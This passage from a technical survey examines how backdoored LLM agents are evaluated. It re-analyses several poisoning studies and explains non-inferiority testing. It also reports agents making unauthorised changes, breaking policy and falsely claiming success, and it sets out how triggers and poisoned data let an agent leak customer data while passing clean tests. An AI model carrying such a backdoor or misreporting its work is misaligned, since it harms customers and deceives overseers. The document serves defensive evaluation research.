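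The table gives the follow step ratio on episodes without the trigger, averaged over five runs. Each cell shows the control's score, followed by the scores of two backdoored models made with different fine-tuning methods.

| Model | Linux | Online shopping | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 6B | 70.9% → 61.2%, 71.5% | 100.0% → 86.4%, 99.1% | 69.2% → 76.9%, 76.9% |
| AgentLM 7B | 66.8% → 68.3%, 68.3% | 92.8% → 94.0%, 97.9% | 69.2% → 69.2%, 92.3% |
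| AgentLM 13B | 69.0% → 69.0%, 64.7% | 92.4% → 97.9%, 97.7% | 69.2% → 92.3%, 69.2% |

The attack success rate was at least 85% in every case. Wang and colleagues describe the clean scores as close to the controls' and attribute the differences to random variation. Of the 18 comparisons, 11 show a gain, three no change and four a loss, which mostly supports their explanation. But the two largest losses, of 13.6 and 9.7 points, both come from ChatGLM3 6B with the same fine-tuning method. The other method left that model's scores on the same tasks almost unchanged. The losses could come from the tampered data or from the method itself, and finding out which would require testing a model tuned by that method on clean data.

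The test sets also seem to have been very small. Every Mind2Web score in the table is a multiple of 1/13 (69.2% is 9/13, 76.9% is 10/13 and 92.3% is 12/13). The test set therefore most likely had 13 items, so each item would change the score by 7.7 points. The attack success rates on the Linux tasks are all multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 episodes. These sizes are inferred from the scores, but they are consistent with using a tenth of a small collection for testing.

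As described earlier, a step score can make a loss look milder than it is. If a task took five independent steps, all of which had to be right, the two Linux scores for ChatGLM3 6B would give these chances of finishing:

$$0.709^5 \approx 0.18 \quad \text{before, and} \quad 0.612^5 \approx 0.09 \quad \text{after.}$$

By this rough calculation, the agent would lose about a seventh of its correct steps but half of its completed tasks.

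Hu and colleagues measured whether the agent could write a correct command. Unlike the other studies, theirs introduced the tampered data during pretraining, before the model learned to act as an agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, then turned them into command-line agents using clean data. The control for each size was trained the same way on untampered text.

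The test consisted of 300 English requests from NL2SH-ALFA. One score is the share of answers whose first token, usually a program name, matches the first token of the reference command. The other is the share of answers that match the whole reference command exactly.

| 4-billion-parameter agents | Control | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| First token correct | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Exact match | 11.9% | 11.5% |
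| Average on five general benchmarks, after pretraining | 58.3% | 58.5% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that testing on clean inputs shows no sign of the backdoor. Their scores support this for single commands. The first-token score is lenient, because an agent can choose the right program and still get the rest of the command wrong. Neither score covers longer tasks, because NL2SH-ALFA doesn't test them.

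The gain of 2.6 points on the first token isn't evidence that the tampering helped. The control is a single trained model, and its score would have a standard error of about 2.8 points if it attempted each of 300 requests once. The backdoored score is an average over several models, because Hu and colleagues trained every poisoned version with three seeds.

### Task success against a clean-tuned control

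Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on AgentInstruct and trained two control models. They trained one on only the original data and the other on that data plus 50 harmless trajectories. These covered the same requests as the 50 tampered trajectories in the backdoored model's training data, so the two datasets matched in size and subject. In the experiment below, the trigger appeared in the user's request and the attack success rate (ASR) was 100%.

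| Ordinary tasks | Original data only | With 50 harmless trajectories | With 50 tampered trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores, success rate | 86% | 80% | 82% |
| Mind2Web, correct steps | 4.52% | 5.88% | 5.20% |
| Knowledge graph, F1 score | 17.96 | 14.21 | 12.17 |
| Linux, success rate | 11.11% | 15.65% | 11.81% |
| Database, success rate | 28.00% | 28.00% | 23.67% |
| Online shop, average reward | 58.64 | 61.74 | 60.75 |

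The backdoored agent scored below the better-matched control on five of the six tests. Yang and colleagues acknowledge "some adverse effects" on ordinary tasks, and suggest that changing how an agent begins one type of task can affect how it begins others. However, the losses are hard to separate from noise. The two harmless controls differ by 6 points on household chores and 4.5 on Linux, both more than the backdoored agent lost on any test. Its clearest loss would be 13 of AgentBench's 300 database tasks. The Linux and Mind2Web scores are so low that they had little room to fall.

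In a second experiment, the trigger appeared in what the environment returned, and the backdoored agent scored about as well as its control on ordinary tasks. In a third, the backdoor changed only which tool the agent used for translation, and Yang and colleagues found that the agent's pass rate on 100 unrelated requests was similar to the control's.

They also scored the shopping requests that contained the trigger, using two measures that gave opposite results. In the first experiment, the backdoored agent finished more of these requests than the better-matched control, with a pass rate of 94% compared with 84%. But its average reward, which reflects how well the purchase met the customer's requirements, was lower, at 48.33 compared with 61.78.

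Boisvert and colleagues compare task success most directly. The 2026 revision of their October 2025 study reports results for Qwen2.5 models on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks, with three trials per task. The clean-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.74%, the figure used earlier as the worked example for standard errors.

| Model | 3B, success rate | 3B, ASR | 7B, success rate | 7B, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
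| Untuned | 8.99% | – | 22.61% | – |
| Tuned on clean data | 36.81% | – | 41.74% | – |
| Poisoned, smallest share of tampered data | 33.04% | 47.04% | 35.40% | 99.70% |
| Poisoned, middle share | 34.49% | 99.66% | 36.52% | 100% |
| Poisoned, largest share | 29.57% | 100% | 39.13% | 100% |

(In the original table, the label on the 35.40% row calls the model clean-tuned. Its ASR shows that this is a slip.)

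In these rows, all six poisoned models score below their clean-tuned controls, although Boisvert and colleagues write that the success rates of compromised models "consistently match clean baselines". The gaps are 6.3, 5.2 and 2.6 percentage points for the larger model and 3.8, 2.3 and 7.2 for the smaller one. The agent with the 6.3-point gap completes 35.40% of tasks, about 15% fewer than its control.

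There are also reasons to doubt that the tampering caused a loss. If it had, scores should have fallen as the share of tampered data rose, but the larger model's scores increased. The three poisoned models of each size are compared with the same control, so if that control scored well by chance, all three would look worse. The next section tests whether chance could explain the 6.3-point gap.

The same agents also attempted τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, which were not part of their training. The clean-tuned 7B agent passed 18.00%, and the poisoned 7B agents passed 14.67%, 12.00% and 16.67%. The clean-tuned 3B agent passed 14.67%, and the poisoned 3B agents passed 13.33%, 14.67% and 15.33%. Even the clean-tuned agents passed so few tasks that damage from poisoning would be hard to detect.

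It is unclear whether the shop success rates come from episodes with or without the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues define the ASR on episodes that contain the trigger, but define the success rate only as the share of tasks completed. Their conclusion refers to the models' results on "benign tasks", which suggests that the trigger was absent.

The shop success rates probably measure clean performance, but the printed error margins leave some doubt. The margins for the success rates fit the full 345 episodes, while the margin for the 47.04% attack rate fits only about 290. For the attack rate, the researchers may have counted only episodes in which the agent came across the trigger, and these could be separate runs or part of the same 345. In their sample episode, the agent carries out the planted action and then completes the customer's request, so an episode with a trigger could still pass.

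### Utility against the base model

Huang and colleagues measure clean performance on AgentDyn's ordinary tasks and call it benign utility. The tasks are divided into three groups, with 26 daily-life tasks, 16 banking tasks and 40 workspace tasks. Within a group, a change in the result of one task moves a model's score by 2.5 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on the group's size. They compare benign utility with the untuned model's score, which ranges from 50% to 69%, rather than with 100%.

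Huang and colleagues trained a control on ordinary trajectories alone, but it completed none of the 26 daily-life tasks. It never closed the reasoning section of its output, so its tool calls stayed inside that section and the scaffold didn't detect them. On the workspace tasks it scored 50%, against 68% for the untuned model. Huang and colleagues attribute these results to the narrow training data, which covered only eight task templates in each of these two groups. Almost any backdoored agent would seem undamaged compared with such a control. Using the untuned model for comparison avoids this problem but has the usual drawbacks of an untuned control.

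Huang and colleagues report that average utility stayed within the 50% to 69% range after they planted the backdoors. These averages pool several models, some of which did much worse, so a developer who downloads one model cannot rely on the average to predict its success rate. Five of the backdoored workspace models completed 40%, 57%, 60%, 62% and 68% of the tasks. Two daily-life models completed only six of 26 tasks, or 23%, while their attack success rate was 100%.

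The study is mainly about how to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Measuring utility would also show whether a defence made the agent safe by making it useless. One of the two removal methods lowered utility by about 4 points.

Boisvert and colleagues also compare some of their agents only with the untuned model. On WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks, run twice, success rose from 0.6% to 17.0% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.6% to 16.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. They take such gains as a sign that improved performance can mask a backdoor. It can if a developer looks only at the base model, but a comparison with a model that starts at 0.6% is a weak test of whether the tampering did damage. In one variant of the web experiment, success fell from 21.6% to 11.4% as the share of tampered data rose, which the researchers describe as a loss of general ability.

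### Planted behaviour without the trigger

The false trigger rate can reveal a fault that neither the success rate nor the ASR would show. Huang and colleagues define the two rates of planted behaviour as

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{planted behaviour} \mid \text{trigger}), \qquad \text{FTR} = P(\text{planted behaviour} \mid \text{no trigger}).$$

Most of their models had an FTR of zero. One workspace model completed 80% of ordinary tasks, 12 points more than the untuned model, and had an ASR of 88%. It also carried out the planted behaviour in 18% of episodes without the trigger, so a developer who read its trajectories would soon notice, even though the attack looks very successful by the first two figures. Another model had an ASR of 50% and an FTR of 43%. Because the trigger made little difference to its behaviour, it is better described as badly behaved than as backdoored.

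The choice of trigger-free inputs matters because an agent is most likely to react by mistake to something that resembles the trigger. Hu and colleagues tested ordinary NL2SH-ALFA requests and copies of their attack requests in which a neutral identifier replaced the trigger. After the full training process, the planted behaviour never appeared on the ordinary requests and appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts on the altered copies. Up to 1.0% of the copies produced it at least once in 32 attempts. The clean models never showed the behaviour when given the triggers, so it must have come from the tampered data.

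A zero from a small test is weaker evidence. If none of $n$ independent tasks sets off the behaviour, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Wang and colleagues report that the planted behaviour never appeared in tests without the trigger. If their Linux test had 20 tasks, as its scores suggest, that result is still consistent with the behaviour appearing on up to 14% of trigger-free Linux tasks.

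### The measures side by side

The table shows one comparison from each study. The scores aren't comparable between rows.

| Study | Model | Measure of ordinary ability | Control | Control → backdoored | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ChatGLM3 6B | Correct steps, Linux (probably 20 episodes) | Same model, not tuned further | 70.9% → 61.2% | 85.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Success, database (apparently 300 tasks) | Tuned with extra harmless data | 28.00% → 23.67% | 100% |
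| Boisvert and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Success, 115 shop tasks, three trials | Tuned on clean data | 41.74% → 35.40%, 36.52%, 39.13% | 99.7–100% |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 72B | Success on coding tasks, under attack | Same agent, not attacked | 78.45% → 75.89% | 88.34% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Success, 40 workspace tasks | Untuned base | 68% → 40–68% (five models) | 90–100% |
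| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, trained from scratch | First token of a command, 300 requests | Same process, clean text | 64.6% → 67.2% | 50.9% per attempt |

All six studies measure ordinary ability only by average scores on fixed sets of tasks, and most compare each backdoored agent with a single control. They also tend to use test sets of similar size to check whether the backdoor works and whether ordinary work has suffered. A working backdoor usually raises the rate of planted behaviour from about zero to nearly 100%, which 20 episodes are enough to show. Damage to ordinary work may be only a few points, which takes hundreds or thousands of episodes to detect. The researchers describe clean scores as close to or matching the control's, but none of them states how large a loss would have counted as damage.

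## Deciding whether clean performance was kept

Researchers often say that an agent kept its clean performance because its success rate did not differ significantly from the control's. This is weak evidence, because even a real loss is seldom significant in a small test, so running fewer episodes makes the claim easier to support. Suppose an agent passes about 40% of tasks and fine-tuning lowers that rate by 5 percentage points. The usual significance test detects this loss about 12% of the time with 115 independent episodes per agent, and about 27% of the time with 345.

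*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) compares two sets of written instructions for an agent on 40 tasks. The success rate was 3.3 points lower with one set than with the other, with a 95% interval from −13.3 to +6.7 points. The difference isn't significant, but the true loss could be 13 points.

The same problem affects compressed models, whose developers round the weights to save memory. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found that none was backed by a threshold, set beforehand, for how large a loss would count as a difference.

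### The non-inferiority test

A *non-inferiority test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the new agent is worse than the control by at least a fixed margin. The tester then needs enough evidence to reject this. Let $\Delta$ be the new agent's true success rate minus the control's, and let $m$ be the largest acceptable loss. The test has four steps:

1. Fix $m$ before seeing any results.
2. Run both agents on the same tasks and calculate the observed difference $\hat\Delta$.
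3. Calculate its standard error and the lower end of its interval, $L = \hat\Delta - z \times \text{SE}$.
4. Accept the new agent only if $L > -m$.

With $z = 1.645$, $L$ is the lower end of a 90% interval, and the test has about a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an agent whose true loss equals the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses the stricter 2.5% level, which corresponds to $z = 1.96$ and a 95% interval.

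Suppose the margin is 5 points and the new agent scores 1 point below the control. If the standard error is 2 points, $L$ is −4.3 and the agent passes. If the standard error is 4 points, $L$ is −7.6 and it fails, though the observed loss is the same. Failing means only that the test couldn't rule out a true loss of more than 5 points.

An *equivalence test* also limits how much better the new agent may be, by requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between $-m$ and $+m$. It suits a claim that a change made no practical difference. For example, *NOLLI* (2026) used it to check that English and Korean versions of a puzzle benchmark were about equally hard. A developer replacing an agent usually has no reason to reject an improvement, so non-inferiority is the better test.

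A loss can be statistically significant and still acceptable. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) stored some of a model's intermediate values at lower precision and measured a loss of 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions. With a standard error of 0.19 points, the loss was highly significant, but $L$ is about −1.1, so the model would pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin.

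### Setting the margin from the cost of failures

The margin should depend on what a failed task costs. Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 requests a month, each failure costs 6 dollars of staff time, and a cheaper fine-tuned agent would save 1,800 dollars a month. Each percentage point drop in the success rate adds 100 failures a month, which cost 600 dollars. A 3-point drop would cancel the saving, so the margin should be smaller than 3 points.

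Some failures also do more harm than others. An agent that hands a difficult refund to a human does less harm than one that refunds the wrong customer. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* recommends a smaller margin when a wrong action is much worse than a human review.

The same margin can also mean different things at different success rates. A 5-point drop cuts successes by one eighth for an agent that passes 40% of tasks, but doubles failures for one that passes 95%.

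The margin also has to account for grader errors. With the grader in the earlier worked example, a true loss of 5 points appears as a measured loss of 4.25 points, so the margin for the measured rates should be 4.25 points.

A developer who compares each new version of an agent only with the last can miss small losses that add up. Five updates that each lower the score by 2 points would all be within a 3-point margin, but together they would lower it by 10. Comparing every version with the same reference agent prevents this.

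### Noise and the margin

Some researchers base the margin on noise instead. *Operon-S1* (2026), a study of biomedical agents, sets it at 1.25 times the standard deviation between runs when there are five baseline runs. For the standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured in coding agents, this rule would give margins from 0.9 to 2.3 points, and the noisiest agent would get the most lenient margin.

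In *ETA*, Mitra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that stops reasoning early once a tool's result is ready. They first ran three comparisons on 155 τ²-bench tasks between set-ups that should perform equally well. The largest difference was 3.18 points, which they used as the margin, the largest drop they would accept. The faster agent scored 2.02 points above the main baseline, and the lower end of the interval was −2.22, within the margin, so it passed. The score was the share of reference actions that the agent matched, so the result doesn't directly measure task success.

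A margin based on noise reflects how small a drop the benchmark can detect, which may have little to do with how much loss a user can accept. If failures are serious enough to require a 2-point margin and the benchmark is too noisy to test it, the evaluation needs more episodes.

Variation between training runs matters too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They calculated that detecting a 6.3-point effect against this variation would take about 11 training runs per condition, and a 3.2-point effect about 40.

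Studies of tool-using agents report less variation. *DAGent* (2026) reports standard deviations below 1.6 points across three seeds. *TreeHCA* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.75 and 1.27 points for the overall scores of two models, but as high as 4.53 points on a single benchmark.

This variation matters for a claim about the training data, such as "these trajectories do no harm". A developer can ignore it if they only want to know whether one finished agent is good enough to release.

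### Fixing the margin before the results

A tester who picks the margin after seeing the interval can nearly always find one that the agent passes. *CoVeR* (2026), which tests a cheaper search agent, fixed a 2-point margin before its full run and also reported results for 1 and 1.5 points. Only one comparison remained undecided, at the 1-point margin. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) chose its 3-point margin after seeing the data. It discloses this and reports that its verdicts would be the same for any margin in the narrow range from 2.6 to 3.1 points.

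Publishing $L$ lets readers apply their own margins. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests for margins that depend on the data.

### The verdict on one poisoned agent

The clean-tuned 7-billion-parameter agent trained by Boisvert and colleagues passed 41.74% of its shop episodes, and the agent with the smallest share of tampered data passed 35.40%. Each ran 345 episodes. If we treat these as independent, the difference is −6.34 points, with a standard error of

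$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4174 \times 0.5826}{345} + \frac{0.3540 \times 0.6460}{345}} \approx 0.0370.$$

The 95% interval runs from −13.6 to +0.9 points. It includes zero, so the difference isn't significant in the usual two-sided test. (A one-sided test that looks only for a loss would just reach significance, with a p-value of 0.043.)

The poisoned agent also fails a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, because $L$ is −12.4. It would pass only with a margin larger than 12.4 points, which is about 30% of the control's success rate. The data therefore don't show either that performance was kept or that it fell by more than 5 points.

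The poisoned agent had little chance of passing this test. Even if it had matched the control's 41.74% exactly, $L$ would have been −6.2. It needed to score more than one percentage point above the control to pass.

This agent also had the largest gap of the three poisoned 7B agents, so choosing it exaggerates the likely loss. The average gap across all three is −4.7 points (95% interval −10.7 to +1.3), which also fails a 5-point margin because the interval extends below −5.

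The episodes aren't independent, so the table shows the interval recalculated with the within-task correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier. Accounting for clustering by task widens the interval, and pairing the two agents' results task by task narrows it.

| Treatment of the episodes | Standard error | 95% interval | $L$ at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3.70 | −13.6 to +0.9 | −12.4 |
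| Clustered by task, agents not paired | 5.23 | −16.6 to +3.9 | −14.9 |
| Paired, agents' chances correlate at 0.9 | 2.98 | −12.2 to −0.5 | −11.2 |
| Paired, same loss on every task | 2.62 | −11.5 to −1.2 | −10.6 |

The poisoned agent fails the 5-point margin in every row. The loss is statistically significant only in the paired rows, and we can't determine from the published averages how strongly the two agents' results correlate.

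All of these intervals concern two particular trained models. A claim about this kind of poisoning in general must also account for variation between training runs. If that variation had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error in the third row would rise to 3.66, and the interval would include zero again.

### How many episodes the test needs

Suppose both agents truly pass a share $p$ of tasks, and the tester wants an 80% chance of confirming non-inferiority at the 5% level. The number of independent episodes per agent is

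$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

The 0.842 is the standard normal quantile for 80% power. With $p = 0.40$ and $m = 0.05$, each agent needs about 1,190 episodes. A 10-point margin requires about 300 per agent, and a 2-point margin about 7,400.

These numbers apply only if fine-tuning did no damage. If the new agent is truly 2 points worse, a 5-point margin leaves only 3 points to spare, and the test needs about 3,300 episodes per agent.

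An equivalence test needs more episodes because the interval must lie within both limits. The original example needs about 1,640 per agent. Singh's tables use 0.842 for equivalence tests as well, which gives only about 60% power when the true difference is zero. The correct value is 1.282, which raises the sample sizes in the tables by about 39%.

Agent studies are often far too small to show that clean performance was kept. *Stateful CARS* (2026) set a generous 10-point margin before testing agents on 15 τ-bench tasks. Four of its six comparisons failed because their intervals were too wide. Two runs of the same configuration gave opposite differences, −13.3 and +13.3 points. The study reports no conclusion about non-inferiority and estimates that it would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks to reach one.

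### Tasks won and lost

Pairing reduces the number of episodes because tasks on which both agents pass, or both fail, add nothing to the difference. If each agent tries each of $N$ tasks once, let $b$ be the number that only the control passes and $c$ the number that only the new agent passes. Then

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{c-b}{N}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

The table shows one real comparison and two invented ones. The real one is from *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (Wu and Lim, 2026). The new agent uses a small, fast model for routine decisions, while the control uses a large model throughout.

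| Comparison | Both pass | Only control passes | Only new agent passes | Both fail | Difference | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lim, 100 tasks | 87 | 1 | 8 | 4 | +7.0 | +2.2 |
| Invented, few changes, 300 tasks | 112 | 8 | 8 | 172 | 0 | −2.2 |
| Invented, many changes, 300 tasks | 72 | 48 | 48 | 132 | 0 | −5.4 |

All the agents in the two invented comparisons complete 40% of tasks. With a 5-point margin, the new agent with few changes passes and the one with many changes fails. Without pairing, both would have failed because $L$ would have been −6.6.

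Wu and Lim use a 2-point margin, which is very small for 100 tasks. An agent that tied with its control could pass only if the two got the same result on every task. Their new agent passes this comparison because it did better than the control.

The tester can replace $2p(1-p)$ in the sample-size formula with the share of tasks on which the agents' results differ. If they differ on 20% of tasks, testing for a 5-point margin requires about 495 tasks instead of 1,190. But even two runs of the same agent would differ on 24% of tasks if its success rate were 40% and the within-task correlation were 0.5, so in that case the tester should plan for at least 590 tasks.

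τ-bench has only 115 shop tasks, so the tester would have to repeat them. Under the same assumptions, six trials per task are enough for a claim about those 115 tasks. A claim about similar shop tasks takes eleven, if the two agents' chances correlate at 0.9.

### When the average stands still

Many individual results can change while the average score barely moves. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In the median comparison, 12% of questions changed between right and wrong, while the median change in score was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right. The most extreme case was a test of 198 questions, where 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

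*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains why compressed models lose and gain nearly equal numbers of correct answers on multiple-choice tests. Compression changes wrong answers more often than right ones, and a changed wrong answer on a four-choice question becomes right more than a third of the time. Agents don't choose from four options, so this explanation may not apply to them.

A large number of changed results doesn't prove that a model got worse. Kübler and colleagues reran one model with no intended change to its behaviour, sometimes on different hardware or software, and 1.3% to 2.8% of its results changed. Two compressed versions changed 8.7% and 9.0% of results, but only the second had a significant loss. A loss is significant only if $b$ exceeds $c$ by more than chance would explain.

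Kübler and colleagues also suggest leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change, since they take time and add no information. This is riskier for a fine-tuned agent, because if training breaks one tool, the damage will appear on tasks that the control always passed, which are among those a tester would have removed. The tester also has to widen the margin when leaving out tasks, because a 5-point loss over 300 tasks is 15 tasks, which is 10 points if only 150 tasks are kept.

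To separate ordinary variation from the effect of training, the tester can run the control twice and count the tasks whose outcome changes. If outcomes differ on 24% of tasks between the two control runs and on 26% between the control and the fine-tuned agent, training has probably changed little on individual tasks. If the second figure is 40%, training has changed a lot, even if both agents have the same success rate.

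## What an unchanged success rate can miss

The best clean-performance result a fine-tuned agent can get is to pass a strict non-inferiority test against a matched control with hardly any change in its individual results. An agent with this result could still have a backdoor, and it could do harm even in episodes that the grader passes.

### Why clean scores can't exclude a backdoor

An ideal backdoored agent follows the normal policy whenever the trigger is absent. On a task that never shows it the trigger, it chooses its first action with the same probabilities as a normal agent, the environment responds with the same probabilities, and so on until the episode ends. Every possible episode $e$ therefore has the same probability under both agents, and for any grader $g$

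$$\mathbb{E}\left[g(e) \mid \text{backdoored agent, no trigger}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[g(e) \mid \text{normal agent, no trigger}\right].$$

Running more episodes only measures the two agents' shared success rate more precisely. Switching to pass^k, using a stricter grader or having a person read every trajectory doesn't distinguish the agents either, because their trajectories have the same distribution.

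In practice, some backdoored agents are slightly worse at ordinary tasks, but harmless fine-tuning can have the same effect, so a small loss is weak evidence of a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, in theory, an attacker can use digital signatures to construct backdoors that no efficient tester can detect just by querying the model. The constructions are for supervised learning models, and they don't show that backdoors learned from tampered trajectories are equally well hidden.

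### The chance of meeting the trigger

A benchmark might contain the trigger by accident. If a share $q$ of tasks contain it, the probability that none of $n$ independently drawn tasks contains it is $(1-q)^n$.

| Share of tasks with the trigger | Chance that 115 tasks all miss it | Tasks needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 89% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | about 30,000 |

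Running each task three times improves these odds only if the trigger is in something that changes between episodes, such as the simulated customer's wording, and not in the task itself. If it does change between episodes, 345 episodes would have only about a 3% chance of missing a trigger that appears in 1% of them on average.

Even the last row of the table may be too optimistic, because the attacker chooses the trigger. WebArena's pages are fixed copies on the tester's machines, so text that an attacker later adds to a live website can't appear in the test.

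If a tester watches for a particular harmful action and sees none in 345 independent episodes, the formula given earlier for a false trigger rate of zero puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 0.9%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 monthly requests could have 86 harmful episodes a month. If the behaviour depends entirely on the task, three trials of a task count as one, and the limit rises to 2.6% for the 115 tasks. Both limits apply only to requests like the ones in the test.

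A clean record is still some evidence that an agent does no harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of this evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. An agent that does harm on 1% of tasks has a 31% chance of a clean record on 115 tasks, while an agent that never does harm is certain to have one. A tester who thought the two equally likely before seeing a clean record should afterward put the chance that the agent is the harmful one at 24%. If the harmful agent does harm on 0.1% of tasks, that chance drops only from 50% to 47%. Kaur concludes that existing safety benchmarks are large enough to detect common kinds of harm but far too small to detect rare ones.

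Some methods try to estimate rare failures from small tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability that each query will produce a bad response, which can be above zero even if no bad response occurs in the test. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But an ideal backdoor doesn't change these probabilities on queries without the trigger, so testing only such queries reveals no trend that could be used to forecast the backdoor's effects.

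*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance that the next session will show a previously unseen kind of failure. A classic estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of episodes. If six kinds of failure each appeared once in 345 episodes, the estimate would be 6/345, or 1.7%. This works only if future sessions come from the same population as the test sessions, and an attacker can violate that condition by withholding the trigger until deployment.

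### Harm outside the graded state

The agent's score may not change even if it encounters the trigger and carries out the planted behaviour. Suppose the agent handling Mei Davis's return also has an email tool. It returns the bottle, tells her both amounts, and emails her home address to a stranger. The database matches the reference and both amounts appear in the agent's messages, so τ-bench's grader passes the episode, as it would without the email.

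If the agent had instead changed her address in the shop's records, the databases would differ and the episode would fail. The grader detects unwanted changes only inside the database, so it can't detect when agents leak customer data to an outside server, as Boisvert and colleagues trained theirs to do.

Agents without a backdoor also do things nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on a linked internal ticket. A program extracts every successful change from the trajectory and compares it with the list, separately from checking whether the agent achieved the goal.

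Eleven models each attempted every task once. In 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal, the agent also made an unauthorised change. The published rates imply that about three quarters of these cases came from the 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks. On those tasks, the agent should ask a question before changing anything, and every run counts as reaching the goal because there is no goal to check. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that reached the goal included an unauthorised change.

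The success rate was a poor guide to how often agents made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and 7.5% respectively. About half of all runs with such changes affected someone outside the organisation, for instance through an email to a customer.

### Successes reached improperly

An agent can also reach the right result by breaking the rules or misleading the customer. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models four times on each of τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. GPT-5 then judged every episode, using the policy, the correct solution and the full transcript. It checked whether the agent

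- followed the policy,
- described the policy correctly,
- did what it claimed to have done,
- reported data accurately,
- respected the customer's stated wishes, and
- answered the customer's questions.

Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of the successes did not meet all six conditions required to count as proper. The table shows the success rates before and after removing those successes.

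| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, success rate | 79% → 58% | 61% → 27% | 68% → 16% |
| Airline, success rate | 60% → 44% | 48% → 30% | 40% → 9% |
| Shop, pass^4 | 58% → 24% | 31% → 4% | 46% → 3% |

Mistral-Large-3 scores higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking in the shop by the ordinary success rate, but lower once improper successes no longer count.

A single misquoted rule disqualifies an episode just as a forbidden refund does, so these numbers don't mean that most successes were dangerous. In the airline episodes, false statements about policy or data made up 35% to 65% of the errors, depending on the model. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the rejections. Some of the mistaken rejections came from differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". The review covered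 only rejected successes, so it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

### False claims and invented results

A failed episode scores 0 whether the agent admits the failure or reports success. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 episodes and falsely claims success in 10 of those 40. After fine-tuning, it still fails 40 but falsely claims success in 30. Its success rate is still 60%, but three times as many customers are wrongly told that their problem is solved.

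Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how common such claims are in 9,876 τ²-bench episodes from eight families of models. Of the 1,730 failures, 36% ended with the agent claiming to have done something it hadn't. The share was a little under half in the airline and retail domains but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer also has tools and can check the result. Because telecom is the only domain of this kind, we can't tell whether the customer's checks caused the difference. The share varied even more between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen model trained to reason at length.

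Agents also report results from tools they never ran, often because of the scaffold fault described at the start. Gurram found that Qwen2.5-14B ran tools in 61% of episodes with that scaffold but in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. A tester who changes the scaffold between the control and the fine-tuned agent could therefore mistake the interface's effect for a change in the agent's honesty.

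### What to measure beside the success rate

The most direct addition is a count of unexpected tool calls. A program flags the calls in each trajectory that the task doesn't require. This would catch the email to the stranger if the log covers every tool the agent can use. Cao and colleagues used a similar comparison to check their judge, and it confirmed 155 of the 171 forbidden actions the judge had reported. The comparison also flags harmless extra lookups and correct solutions that use different calls, so it is most useful for calls that change something or send information out.

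A tester can also compare the whole environment before and after each episode, not just the records that the grader reads. Bellibatlu and colleagues similarly wrote rules for what each individual tool must leave unchanged. The comparison needs exceptions for things that normally change, such as timestamps and logs. It can't detect a leak that leaves no trace in the stored data, so the tester should also record outgoing network requests.

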